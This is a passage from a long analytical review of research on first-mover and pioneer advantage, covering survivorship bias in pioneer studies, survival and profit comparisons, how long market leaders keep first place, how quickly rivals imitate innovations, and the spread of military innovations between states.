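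Twelve of 18 pioneers of durable goods failed, compared with 5 of 18 pioneers of non-durable goods. If the two kinds of product were equally risky, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Golder and Tellis attribute the gap to faster technological change in durables, as Suarez and Lanzolla's theory would predict, but didn't measure the pace of change in each category.

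### What leaving out the failures does

The 17 failed pioneers had a market share of zero. The other 19 had an average share of 19%, so the average for all 36 is

(17 × 0% + 19 × 19%) / 36 = 10%

A researcher who could find only the surviving firms would have reported 19%, nearly double the true figure, even with accurate data on every firm in the sample. Omitting the failed firms accounts for about half the gap between the 10% in the archives and the roughly 30% in the surveys.

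Golder and Tellis think much of the remaining gap comes from successful followers that were mistaken for pioneers. They tested this by looking at early leaders, the firms with the largest market share during each category's early growth.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Mean market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer on average (19 years in categories that began before the Second World War and five in later ones). Their mean share was 28%, almost exactly that of the self-described pioneers in PIMS. This is what one would expect if many of those self-described pioneers were really early leaders, but the evidence is only circumstantial because nobody outside PIMS could check the firms' names.

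The comparison of pioneers with early leaders can't show whether firms should wait, although Golder and Tellis suggest that letting others explore a market first may be a good strategy. A firm becomes an early leader by winning the largest share of a growing market, so the group includes only followers that had already succeeded. If ten firms follow a pioneer and one becomes the early leader, the comparison leaves out the other nine. Testing whether firms do better by waiting would require comparing pioneers with all of their followers, including those that failed.

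### How long the pioneers led

In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, Golder and Tellis could also estimate how long the pioneer had stayed in first place. The median and the most common value were both five years, but a few long leads raised the mean to 12. RCA still led in colour television in 1990, 36 years after it entered the market.

Five years is well below the 12 to 52 years it took half of the established leading brands to lose first place. Length-biased sampling probably explains some of the difference, since only Golder and Tellis followed each lead from its beginning. The two studies also covered markets at different stages. A pioneer has to hold its position while the product is still changing, whereas many of the brands in the longer study already led settled markets.

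The five years also include the time before any competitor arrived, when the pioneer was in first place by default and sales were often tiny. The study doesn't record when a rival first had an equivalent product, so the five years measure how long the pioneer stayed in first place, not how long its technological lead lasted.

### How reliable the estimates are

A sample of 36 leaves a lot of room for chance. Wilson's formula for a confidence interval works well with small counts. For a proportion p in a sample of n cases, the 95% interval is

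[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| | Count | Proportion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers that failed | 17 of 36 | 47% | 32% to 63% |
| Pioneers still leading | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4% to 25% |
| Pioneers still leading, consumer-goods sample only | 1 of 17 | 6% | 1% to 27% |

The true failure rate could therefore be as low as a third or as high as nearly two-thirds. Even the top of the range for the proportion still leading is low, and well below the PIMS result that almost half of all pioneers lead their markets.

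These intervals assume that the categories are a random sample, but Golder and Tellis deliberately included markets with famous pioneers and markets with very stable leaders. They argue that these choices favour pioneers, which is convincing for the famous pioneers but less so for the stable markets. If a late entrant already led a stable market by 1923, that stability kept the pioneer out of first place for the next sixty years.

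In his doctoral dissertation, *First Mover or Follower Advantage in a Dynamic Market*, Abel (1995) separately examined 52 categories of consumer and industrial products and found a similar result. Only four of the 52 first entrants, or 7.7% (95% interval 3% to 18%), were still market leaders, and the mean market share of all first entrants was 4.3%. The firms that came to dominate had entered an average of 9.3 years after the first. In more than 80% of the categories, a successful follower had come to be known as the pioneer, the error that Golder and Tellis suspected in the surveys. Golder and Tellis later extended their work to 66 markets and wrote in MarketingProfs that pioneers mostly fail, but that article, adapted from their book, gives no rates to compare.

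All 36 categories in the 1993 study were products that eventually caught on, so its 47% failure rate excludes firms that pioneered products nobody wanted. That rate is therefore too low for a pioneer that doesn't yet know whether its market will exist. If we assume an invented ratio of one unwanted product for each of the 36 successful ones, the failure rate among pioneers would be (17 + 36) / 72, or 74%.

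The study, however, defines "failure" narrowly, as the end of sales in the category under the original brand name. A pioneer that sold its business at a good price to a larger firm, which then changed the name, would count as a failure. Lieberman and Montgomery note that technology start-ups often aim for such a sale.

Golder and Tellis didn't measure profit either, and they acknowledge that some of the failed pioneers may have earned a good return before failing. Using PIMS, which does include profits, Robinson and colleagues report that pioneers lost 40 cents per dollar of sales in their first four years, against 13 cents for early followers. Among businesses five to eight years old, pioneers earned 11 cents per dollar and early followers 6. But the older group is a different set of businesses and leaves out any that had already closed, so survivorship bias may also explain part of the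 apparent recovery. Boulding and Christen, who also used PIMS, estimated that pioneers are more profitable than followers for about 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that.

### Was Xerox a pioneer?

The most serious disagreement is over what counts as one market. Golder and Tellis classify Xerox, which most people think of as the pioneer of copying machines, as a late entrant because 3M had been selling its Thermofax copier since 1950 and Xerox entered only in 1959. *Business Week* wrote that year that about 30 companies already made copying machines and that Xerox would face plenty of competition.

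Lieberman and Montgomery call this classification inappropriate because they consider Xerox the pioneer of a separate market, plain-paper copying. Robinson and colleagues report that earlier machines needed coated paper and cost 19 to 25 cents a copy, while the Xerox 914 used ordinary paper and cost about 5 cents a copy. Customers began to copy things they would never have copied before and didn't regard the two kinds of machine as close substitutes.

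Robinson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to other categories. The early disposable nappy Chux was expensive and crude, and parents used it mainly when travelling, so they count Pampers as the pioneer of nappies for home use. Whitman's sold chocolate in blocks of a pound or more, so they count Hershey as the pioneer of the chocolate bar. They also require a pioneer to reach a competitive scale. Trommer's Red Letter, which Golder and Tellis count as the first light beer, came from a local brewer and was on the market for about six weeks, so Robinson and colleagues instead choose Miller Lite, the first to be distributed nationally. They reclassify eight current leaders as pioneers, which raises the number of pioneers still leading from four to 12 of 36, or from 11% to 33%.

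Robinson and Urban had a stake in the outcome because they had produced much of the survey evidence that Golder and Tellis were criticising. Their point about Trommer's is still fair, since a beer that sold for six weeks in one region had little chance to gain the advantages that pioneers have in theory. But a rule that counts only firms with national distribution excludes many failures by definition, which brings back part of the bias that the archival method was meant to remove.

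Golder and Tellis had anticipated the argument about narrow markets. They defined a category as a group of products that consumers regard as substitutes, and kept the categories broad so that evidence could disprove the theory of pioneer advantage. Almost every successful product is the first of its kind if the kind is narrow enough. They also included five fairly narrow categories, such as diet cola and dandruff shampoo, and the pioneer no longer led in any of them.

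Robinson and colleagues redraw a market only where doing so turns the current leader into a pioneer. They don't search for other narrow markets in which the pioneer disappeared. Their evidence also varies in quality. For razors, they report finding no references to Star and say that Gillette is widely recognised as the inventor, but successful latecomers tend to gain that recognition too. Twelve of 36 is therefore better read as an upper limit for this sample than as a corrected estimate. Even if all eight of the displaced pioneers were among the 17 failures, nine of the 36 pioneers, or 25%, would still have failed.

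The right definition depends on the question. The narrow category is better for measuring how long a firm has something that nobody else has, because Xerox could make cheap copies on plain paper and 3M could not. That measurement also requires the date on which a competitor could do the same, which neither side of the dispute provides. A prediction requires a category that people could have recognised at the time. Robinson and colleagues concede that even industry experts did not see plain-paper copying as a new market when Xerox entered, so a forecaster in 1959 would have had to treat the company as one more entrant in a crowded field.

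## Pioneers and followers tracked over time

Golder and Tellis found in archival records that 47% of pioneers failed. Judging the risk of going first requires comparing that rate with the failure rate of followers, including those that soon disappeared. If 60% of followers failed, for example, going first would be the safer choice.

### Survival in industrial markets

William Robinson, who had defended the survey evidence against Golder and Tellis, made such a comparison with Sungwook Min in 2002. They used the Thomas Register of American Manufacturers, an annual buying guide that lists the makers of tens of thousands of products. By comparing old and new editions, they found 167 industrial product categories that began between the 1960s and the 1980s with a single manufacturer, which they counted as the pioneer. They then checked each later year until other manufacturers appeared, and counted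 all those that appeared that year as early followers.

| | Pioneers (167) | Early followers (267) |
|---|---|---|
| Survived five years | 87% | 70% |
| Survived ten years | 66% | 48% |
| Average yearly exit rate, years 1 to 5 | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| Average yearly exit rate, years 6 to 10 | 5.4% | 7.3% |

The annual exit rates follow from the survival rates. For example, the rate for pioneers in the second period is 1 − (0.66/0.87)^(1/5) = 5.4%. Pioneers left their markets less than half as fast as followers in the first five years, but only about a quarter more slowly in the next five. Pioneers' risk of exit rose as they got older, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an early start keeps strengthening a firm's position.

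Part of the early advantage came from having no competitors. When Robinson and Min counted from the year the pioneer first faced a follower, its ten-year advantage shrank from 18 percentage points to 7, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The advantage shrank even though they left out 13 pioneers that had closed before anyone followed them, which should have made pioneers look better. It became statistically significant again once they allowed for differences such as firm size and industry growth. Being first seems to help a firm survive even after competitors arrive, but probably not by much.

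Early followers survived best when they entered about two years after the pioneer, late enough to learn from it but before it was well established. This doesn't mean that a firm should plan to wait two years, because another firm may enter in the meantime. Robinson and Min counted only the followers that entered in the first year any did, so they didn't track firms that waited and found the market already crowded.

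Robinson and Min's ten-year survival rate of 66% is consistent with Golder and Tellis's lifetime failure rate of 47%. In Robinson and Min's sample, 34% of pioneers were gone after ten years, and at the same average rate 47% would be gone after about 15. Many of the categories that Golder and Tellis studied were much older than that. The longer period is therefore more than enough to explain the higher failure rate, and over a full lifetime Robinson and Min's industrial pioneers might fail even more often than Golder and Tellis's pioneers.

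Other differences make the two rates hard to compare exactly. Golder and Tellis studied consumer goods and included local sellers, whereas the Register leaves out most firms that sell only locally. Golder and Tellis also counted the end of a brand name as a failure, while Robinson and Min counted a firm as gone only when both its name and its address had disappeared from the category. The Register's categories are also very narrow. Its 1999 edition listed 128 kinds of light, so the "pioneer" of airport lights may have been a latecomer to lighting. Both studies leave out new markets that quickly died, and Robinson and Min suspected that the greatest risk comes before a would-be pioneer has anything to sell.

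Studies of other industries disagree about whether the very first firm has an advantage. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a 1995 review in which Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban concluded that order of entry had no relation to long-term survival. The review covered work on cigarettes, Iowa newspapers, chemicals, consumer non-durables and medical imaging. *Creating and Surviving in New Industries* covers about a century of American consumer and industrial innovations. Firms that entered before the number of competitors took off survived best, those that entered between that point and the take-off in sales did less well, and later entrants did worst. But within each of the first two groups, the exact time of entry made no difference. This suggests that entering early helps a firm survive, but that being the very first adds little.

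### Really new products

Most new products are variations on familiar ones. Min's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, *Order of market entry and survival risk in really new versus incremental*, examined whether pioneers do equally well with really new products, again using industrial goods. In markets that began with an incremental innovation, the 184 pioneers survived significantly more often than the 298 early followers. The 55 pioneers of really new products had no such advantage over the 101 early followers in their markets. A pioneer of a really new product knows less about what customers will want, and it may not be able to make the product work as promised.

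The second result is weaker than the first because the sample is small. If pioneers of really new products had the same 18-point advantage in ten-year survival that Robinson and Min found overall, a simple comparison of 55 firms with 101 would still fail to detect it about four times in ten. The advantage may therefore carry over from incremental products to really new ones, but the evidence isn't enough to assume that it does. Incremental markets made up 77% of Min's sample, so an average across all markets mostly describes them.

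A new product can also arrive before the things it depends on. Lieberman and Montgomery describe research by Adner and Kapoor on the machines that print circuits onto semiconductors. Firms that were first with a new generation of machine did badly if the masks and light-sensitive coatings it needed from other companies still had technical problems.

Franco et al. (2009) studied high-technology industries with several generations of product and found that early entry helped only technically strong firms. Technically weak pioneers survived less often than firms that entered the new generation later or stayed out of it. Some of the survival advantage in Robinson and Min's data may therefore come from the pioneers' ability rather than from early entry, because the study's adjustments for size and for whether a firm was new capture only part of a firm's ability.

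### When later technology is better

A follower can use newer equipment and knowledge than the pioneer had. Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002) call the resulting gain a vintage effect. In *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, they model a pioneer that has taken the best market position and later entrants that can offer higher quality at lower cost. They use the model to examine how large the vintage effect must be to outweigh the pioneer's position.

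As a hypothetical example, suppose the pioneer's position is worth $30 per customer. If each year of progress improves the product by $5, a follower needs technology six years newer than the pioneer's to match its offer. If progress is worth $15 a year, the follower needs technology only two years newer, so the same position protects the pioneer for a third as long. This assumes the pioneer can't upgrade. A pioneer that adopts new equipment as quickly as a newcomer does loses nothing.

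In their data on 36 product categories, pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where vintage effects were large, which fits the model. For 12 of the categories they measured what customers cared about. Pioneers did better where people wanted variety, since a newcomer with a different flavour takes only some of the customers. They did worse where people mainly wanted quality, since a better product can take nearly all of them. Golder also co-wrote the archival study of 36 categories, so this result probably explains a pattern in much the same data and shouldn't count as independent evidence that pioneers do badly.

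Besides linking network effects to shorter survival among pioneers, Srinivasan and colleagues found that pioneers that had sold the previous generation of a product survived for less time than pioneers new to the field, according to Lieberman and Montgomery. This is consistent with old products and habits holding a firm back. But both findings compare pioneers only with other pioneers, so they don't rule out that followers fail even faster in markets where pioneers fail quickly.

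### How a late entrant overtakes

Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, in *Late Mover Advantage* (1998), examined the sales of 13 brands in two markets for prescription drugs. In both markets an innovative late entrant had overtaken the pioneer. They split each brand's sales into two parts:

sales in a period = new triers + repeat rate × everyone who tried it earlier

The number of people who try a brand for the first time depends on its marketing, word of mouth, how many potential customers remain, and how widely competing brands have spread. A brand can outsell its rivals by attracting more of these new customers or by persuading more of its earlier ones to buy again. If 100,000 people have already tried it, raising the repeat rate from 40% to 60% adds 20,000 sales without attracting anyone new.

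The innovative late entrants had more potential customers and a higher repeat rate than the pioneers, and they grew faster. As they spread, they slowed the pioneers' growth and made the pioneers' marketing less effective, while the pioneers' spread did the innovative late entrants no measurable harm. Late entrants without an innovation had fewer potential customers, lower repeat rates and less effective marketing than the pioneers.

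Two markets in which the pioneer lost can show how pioneers lose but not how often. Shankar and colleagues cite a study by Lilien and Yoon of French industrial markets, in which the third and fourth entrants succeeded more often than the first two or those that came fifth or later. That pattern would favour a follower that waits for more than one firm to test the market, but Robinson and Min's data can't confirm it because their annual records don't separate second entrants from third and fourth.

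### Profits that reverse

Pioneers can survive and still earn less than their followers. Boulding and Christen estimated in 2003 that a pioneer's profit advantage becomes a disadvantage after 12 to 14 years. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, the pioneers seem to have kept their advantage in market share but lost the one in profit because their costs became higher. The estimate accounts for the possibility that better firms choose to go first, but it has the same survivorship bias as the PIMS data.

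Pioneering can be worthwhile even if the profit advantage later reverses. Suppose a pioneer earns 2 million dollars a year more than a follower for 13 years and 2 million less every year after that. At a discount rate of 10%, the early gains are worth 14.2 million today and the later losses 5.8 million. A firm might reasonably accept that outcome, but a state that wanted a permanent advantage would be less satisfied.

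The timing of early entrants' advantage varies. Luo and Peng found that among foreign-owned manufacturers in China, early entrants earned only a little over half as much on their investment as late entrants in their first three years, although early entry was associated with higher returns on sales and equity overall. The advantage came later for these firms, which were entering a market new to them, often with products that already existed elsewhere.

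### How long leaders keep first place

Many market leaders were never pioneers. Judging how likely leaders are to stay in front also requires comparing them with lower-ranked brands, which Golder followed in his study of the leading brands of 1923. His results from NYU Stern are below.

| Rank in 1923 | Brands | First in 1997 | Failed by 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97 | 23% | 28% |
| Second | 70 | 11% | 39% |
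| Third | 43 | 5% | 58% |
| Fourth | 26 | 4% | 35% |

A brand that led its market in 1923 was about twice as likely as the runner-up to lead it 74 years later. In markets where no brand had a pronounced lead in 1923, 44% of the top brands failed and 15% were still first.

Golder, Irwin and Mitra's later study covered 125 categories, nearly 50 of them based on newer technology. It identified leaders in 1921, 1962, 1982, 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010, according to strategy+business' *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*. Tuck School of Business reports that, across 500 cases of a leader followed from one of these dates to the next, the leader was still first in 330 (66%), a brand that had not led before had replaced it in about 30%, and a former leader had returned to first place in 18 (4%).

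The 66% is difficult to use as a base rate because the gaps between the dates range from 5 to 41 years. If every leader had a 95% chance of keeping first place each year, 77% would remain after five years, 51% after 13 and 12% after 41, so the overall figure depends on how many cases fall in each gap. The sample also excludes products that had declined dramatically, such as typewriters and fountain pens. Leaders that declined along with an old technology are therefore missing, and the results probably overstate how long leads last when technology changes.

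A second dataset covers 883 product categories every quarter from 2003 to 2008. It contains 1,004 cases in which a brand lost first place and regained it within three quarters, but only 219 in which regaining it took four to 16 quarters. A survey taken every five years would make hundreds of these interrupted leads look continuous. The measured length of a lead can therefore depend on how often researchers check who is first, and on whether they treat a three-month drop to second place as ending the lead.

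The time it took half of the leaders to lose first place ranged from 12 to 52 years, partly because of the kind of product. According to *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence*, leaders lasted longest in food and household supplies and lost their position sooner in clothing and durable goods, much as in the 1923 comparison. Leaders were also more likely to keep first place during economic slowdowns. Golder, whose earlier results appear in Tuck School of Business' *Don’t Cry for Coca-Cola*, thinks that leaders in household supplies keep their lead in market share because customers care too little about the products to look for alternatives, a reason that has nothing to do with better technology.

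In *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership*, an undated Tuck School of Business interview, Golder puts the expected duration of leadership at 11 to 16 years in mature markets and says it is shorter for technology products. He doesn't explain how he calculated this. If it is a mean, and leaders lose first place at a steady rate, half of them would lose it within 8 to 11 years (the mean multiplied by ln 2). That is below the entire 12-to-52-year range, so he may be describing a median or using only recent data.

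### Leads that last by luck

Whether 20 years is a long lead depends on how long leads would last if nothing protected them. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate*, proposes a benchmark in which the gap between the top two firms changes at random, with no tendency to widen or narrow. He compares the square roots of their market shares because large firms' shares move by more percentage points, and taking the square root evens this out.

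A standard result about random walks gives the approximate chance that the second firm overtakes the first within T years. If the gap begins at g times the standard deviation of its yearly changes,

chance of being overtaken = 2 × [1 − Φ(g / √T)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With g = 4, the chance is 30% over 15 years, and half of all leaders would still not have lost first place after 35 years. No special ability is needed to produce leads of that length. A firm that happens to get well ahead usually stays there for a long time, because random gains and losses partly cancel out.

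Sutton compared this benchmark with annual market shares in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1999. Mergers were rare in these industries, so a firm could seldom take first place by buying a competitor. The table shows the number of industries in which the second firm had overtaken the first at least once, starting from the fifth year of the data.

| Years since the start | Actual | Expected from luck alone | 95% range |
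|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7 to 11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1 to 16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4 to 18.9 |

Nine of the 11 overtakings happened in the first five years. Leaders that got through those years were rarely overtaken in the next ten, although six or seven more cases would be expected by chance alone. The total of 11 is within the range expected by chance, but the actual numbers fell below that range for two of the four starting dates that Sutton tried. He also looked at 18 industries in which the top two firms had already changed places and divided the remaining years in half. By chance alone, nine of the 18 would be expected to have another change in the second half, but five did.

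Leaders in these industries seem to keep their lead somewhat longer than they would by chance. Leading may help a firm stay ahead, or some leaders may have been better companies all along. Sutton's tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

Few of these results come close to measuring a technological lead. The closest is the delay before a second manufacturer entered Robinson and Min's markets, which was typically about three years. They excluded markets where the second firm took more than ten years to enter, and also those where several firms entered in the first year, though they had data on 67 of these. They didn't record whether the second firm's product was as good as the pioneer's. The other durations in the table refer to survival, profit or first place.

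| Study | Measure | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and Min | Survival for ten years | 167 industrial pioneers and 267 early followers | 66% and 48% |
| Boulding and Christen | Time for which pioneers are more profitable | Surviving businesses in PIMS | 12 to 14 years |
| Golder, in NYU Stern | Leaders of 1923 still first in 1997 | 97 consumer brands | 23% after 74 years |
| *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* | Time for half of leaders to lose first place | 125 consumer categories, 1921 to 2010 | 12 to 52 years |
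| Sutton | Leaders overtaken by the second firm | 45 Japanese industries | 24% within 15 years |

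## How quickly rivals copy an innovation

The time until a competitor starts selling the same kind of product is a closer measure of a technological lead than survival or market share. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time from the first commercial sale to when later competitors began to enter for 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average was almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

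Agarwal and Gort think rivals came to copy innovations sooner mainly because knowledge and skills began to move more easily between firms. An innovator used to have lower costs than any newcomer because only its own people knew how to make the product, and that advantage shrank. Markets also grew, which left more room for a second seller.

Gort and Konakayama (1982), in *A Model of Diffusion In the Production of an Innovation*, pointed out that products differ widely in how long they have a market to themselves. A single long monopoly could therefore have raised the average for its period, but it could hardly explain a fall from 33 years to 3.4. If nine of the innovations date from around 1900 and eight of them had the later average of 3.4 years, the ninth would have had to go unchallenged for about 270 years to bring the average up to 33.

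The recent average may also be too low because of right-censoring. Agarwal and Gort published in 2001, so the longest interval they could have observed was 15 years for a product launched in 1986 and about a century for one launched in 1900.

A steady decline from 33 years to 3.4 means that the interval halved about every 23 years. If that rate had continued, the interval would be roughly nine months in 2026, but the data stop in 1986 and can't show whether it did. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a 2003 study by Vakratsas and colleagues in which followers also entered faster in newer product categories, so at least the direction of the trend has some later support.

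### The cost and time of imitation

Competitors may enter late because copying is hard or because they see no reason to hurry. The economist Edwin Mansfield separated these explanations by asking firms what copying involves. His *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a 1981 study of 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. Competitors had already copied 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what copying would require.

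On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator, including all costs from research to the factory and marketing launch, and took about 70% as long. But for half of the products, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of the original amount. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had experience with related products that rivals could not learn from patents or easily acquire in other ways.

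The 70% is a ratio between the lengths of two projects, so it doesn't measure the length of the lead, which also depends on when the imitator starts. Mansfield's 1985 study of 100 American firms found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year (counted from its introduction, according to Lieberman and Montgomery).

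A hypothetical example shows how much the starting date matters. A firm needs five years to take a product from research to launch. A rival would also need five years to develop it independently, but only 3.5 years (70% as long) if it could study the finished product.

| When the rival starts | Time it needs | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months into the project, when it hears of the decision | 5 years | 1.25 years |
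| On the day of the launch | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| A year after the launch, when the details have leaked | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |

The rival that copies works faster than the rival that does its own research but finishes more than two years later. Keeping a project's existence secret may therefore lengthen a lead more than keeping its design secret.

Firms take longer to build on a rival's product than to learn how it works. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to trace how long ideas take to move between firms. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, whereas Mansfield's firms reported that details leaked in a year.

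In the 1981 study, competitors had copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction. If they did so at a steady rate, half of the products had a competing version after

4 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.4) = 3.0 years

and the mean was about 4.4 years. This is near the 3.4 years in Agarwal and Gort's last period and the typical delay of about three years before a second manufacturer entered Robinson and Min's industrial markets. A few years is thus a reasonable first estimate for successful American products of the 1960s to the 1980s. It doesn't apply to unsuccessful ones, which Mansfield left out of the calculation and which rivals had little reason to copy.

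### What managers expected

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, report the results of the 1983 Yale survey, in which 650 senior research managers from 130 manufacturing industries described what was typical in their industry. One question was how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. This is a stricter test than entry, which a firm could achieve with a poor copy and a handful of customers.

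The table groups 129 industries by their median answer for new products.

| Kind of product | A year or less | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years | Over 5 years, or never in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 6% | 50% | 31% | 13% |
| Major, unpatented | 19% | 69% | 9% | 2% |
| Typical, patented | 34% | 56% | 5% | 5% |
| Typical, unpatented | 66% | 30% | 3% | 1% |

Most innovators had a lead of less than a year on a typical unpatented product. For major patented products, 44% of industries expected a lead of more than three years. Major innovations were also expensive to copy. A third of the industries thought that a copy of a major patented product would cost more than the original research or could not be ready in time. For typical unpatented products, just over half thought a copy would cost at most half as much as the original research.

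The table is based on managers' opinions, and fewer than five managers responded in 85 of the 130 industries, so it is more reliable for the overall pattern than for any single industry. However, their answers fit Mansfield's data from actual products.

### Patents, secrecy and lead time

Patents usually add little to a lead. The firms Mansfield studied estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by 11% for the median patented product. The figure was about 30% for prescription drugs, 10% for chemicals and 7% for electronics and machinery. The firms thought that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for roughly half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%.

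Levin and colleagues explain why drugs and chemicals are exceptions. Showing that two molecules are identical is easy, but showing that components in two complicated machines do the same work in the same way is much harder. Rivals can therefore often "invent around" a patent legally, which managers rated by far the most important limit on what patents can do. Managers also scored each means of protecting an innovation from 1 (useless) to 7 (very effective), and the averages were as follows.

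| Means of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Moving down the learning curve | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Patents that prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 |

Secrecy protects processes better than products because a firm can hide what happens inside its factory but has to show its products to customers. Sales and service ranked first for products, but they protect a firm's income without preventing rivals from copying the technology.

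The managers gave lead time a high score for how well it protects profits. A firm can earn a lot in a short time, so the score is not evidence that leads last long. The managers' answers also show that industries in which lead time was effective were hardly any slower to copy than others.

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports the Carnegie Mellon survey, which repeated much of this work in 1994 with 1,478 industrial research laboratories. The survey found that lead time and secrecy were each effective for just over half of product innovations, and that patents came last. Secrecy was among the top two ways of protecting products in none of the 33 comparable industries in 1983, but in 24 of them by 1994. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31.

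The two surveys differed in their wording and scales, which may explain part of the change. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it, because secrecy also came close behind lead time in a 1995 pilot survey of 236 firms that used a scale like the older one. Firms may have become more secretive because rivals were copying faster. If the secrecy worked, leads may have stopped shrinking after 1986, when Agarwal and Gort's evidence ends.

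Secrecy protects a lead less when rivals do good research of their own. The managers in the Yale survey rated independent research as the best way to learn about a competitor's new product, just ahead of taking it apart and well ahead of hiring the competitor's researchers. Similarly, Mansfield found that countries that spend heavily on research in an industry start making a new product sooner, even when someone else invented it. A lead is therefore likely to be shorter over a rival with strong laboratories than over one that can only copy.

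### From first entry to parity

Agarwal and Gort's interval ends when competitors enter, regardless of how good their products are. It therefore understates the technological lead if the first rival's product is much worse than the innovator's. The interval can also overstate the lead, because firms that could make an equivalent product may choose not to sell it. Nobody may enter an industry for ten years, for example, even though several firms could have done so after two. Mansfield mentions rivals that could have copied a product cheaply but stayed out because they lacked a well-known brand.

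The first rival also catches up much sooner than the last. Mansfield reports that important new techniques generally took more than ten years to spread to all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing. A leader that wants to dominate has only until the fastest rival catches up, but one that just needs an advantage over a particular slow rival has longer.

The number of potential rivals makes a difference too. Suppose that any one of them would take 33 years on average to enter and is equally likely to do so at any moment. If n such firms decide independently,

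average time to the first entry = 33 / n

In this example, an innovator with one potential rival waits an average of 33 years for a competitor, and an innovator with ten waits 3.3. This nearly matches the historical decline, even though no firm in the example has become faster. Agarwal and Gort attribute the decline to easier transfer of knowledge, and they may well be right, but the average would have fallen in the same way if industries had simply gained more firms able to compete.

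In the Yale survey, the usual estimate was that three to five firms could duplicate a major new product, and six to ten a typical one. Many advanced weapons have fewer potential makers. A trend toward faster copying would not carry over to a race between two or three states if it came from a growing number of competitors, but it might if it came from information leaking faster.

### Products that are hard to copy

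Most of the products in these studies are simpler than a modern weapon. Levin and colleagues found that copying was very expensive in a few industries even though patents gave little protection, including guided missiles, welding equipment and food-processing machinery. They suggest that these products are too complex for a rival to learn enough by taking one apart. Managers also placed missiles among the industries that introduced new products fastest. A rival that took years to copy a missile could therefore end up matching one that the leader had already replaced.

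Complexity doesn't always protect a leader in civilian industries. A semiconductor draws on so many patents that hardly any firm can legally make one without a license from its competitors. The established producers therefore license their patents to one another, which gives each access to the others' technology. States that are arming against each other don't share technology this way.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that they are now harder to imitate, even with espionage. Much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of large organisations, which a spy can't steal along with the blueprints. They contrast imperial Germany's quick success in matching Britain's new battleships before the First World War with China's difficulties in matching the American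 F-22 stealth fighter.

If they are right, leads in advanced weapons have grown longer while leads in ordinary products grew shorter. But two cases can't establish a trend across all weapons, and the battleship and the fighter differ in more than complexity. Rivals can also counter a weapon without copying it. A state that can't build a stealth fighter may still be able to improve its radar or attack the airfields the fighters use, and the leader then loses its advantage in power before it loses its technological lead.

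## How military innovations spread between states

A state that can't copy a rival's weapon can try to counter it, seek an ally or drop out of the competition. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain which states copy a new way of fighting, which of them succeed, and what the first state gains in the meantime. According to the theory, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations enough to use it.

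The theory covers what Horowitz calls major military innovations, which are whole systems for applying force rather than technology alone. Carrier warfare, for example, requires pilots who can land on a carrier and officers who plan battles around aircraft, as well as the ship itself. This helps explain why states have sometimes gained so little from inventing something first. *Power and Arms* (Larsen, 2018) retells Horowitz's example of the French navy, which between 1850 and 1880 was first with shell guns, a steam-powered warship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship. None of these gave France dominance over Britain, because disagreements within the navy kept it from incorporating them into its strategy.

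Horowitz argues that wanting a military innovation doesn't make a state able to use it. He was replying to the many scholars who had expected military technology to spread quickly, since a state that falls behind is in danger and can save money by copying research that others have paid for.

### Financial intensity and organizational capital

Financial intensity is the share of its military budget or national income that a state must spend to get the hardware, and how fast it must spend the money. Horowitz judges financial intensity by the cost of each unit and by whether the underlying technology has commercial uses, which give private firms their own reasons to develop it.

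| | Technology with commercial uses | Purely military technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Low unit cost** | Low financial intensity | Medium |
| **High unit cost** | Medium | High |

Cheap equipment also lets an army experiment before it commits. Rifles existed for two hundred years before industrial production made them cheap enough to become common on battlefields. No air force can experiment in the same way with the B-2 bomber, which costs one to two billion dollars a plane.

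Organizational capital is harder to define. Horowitz calls it a "virtual stockpile of change assets", meaning whatever lets a military reorganise when warfare changes. He uses three indicators, and *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies explains how he measures them.

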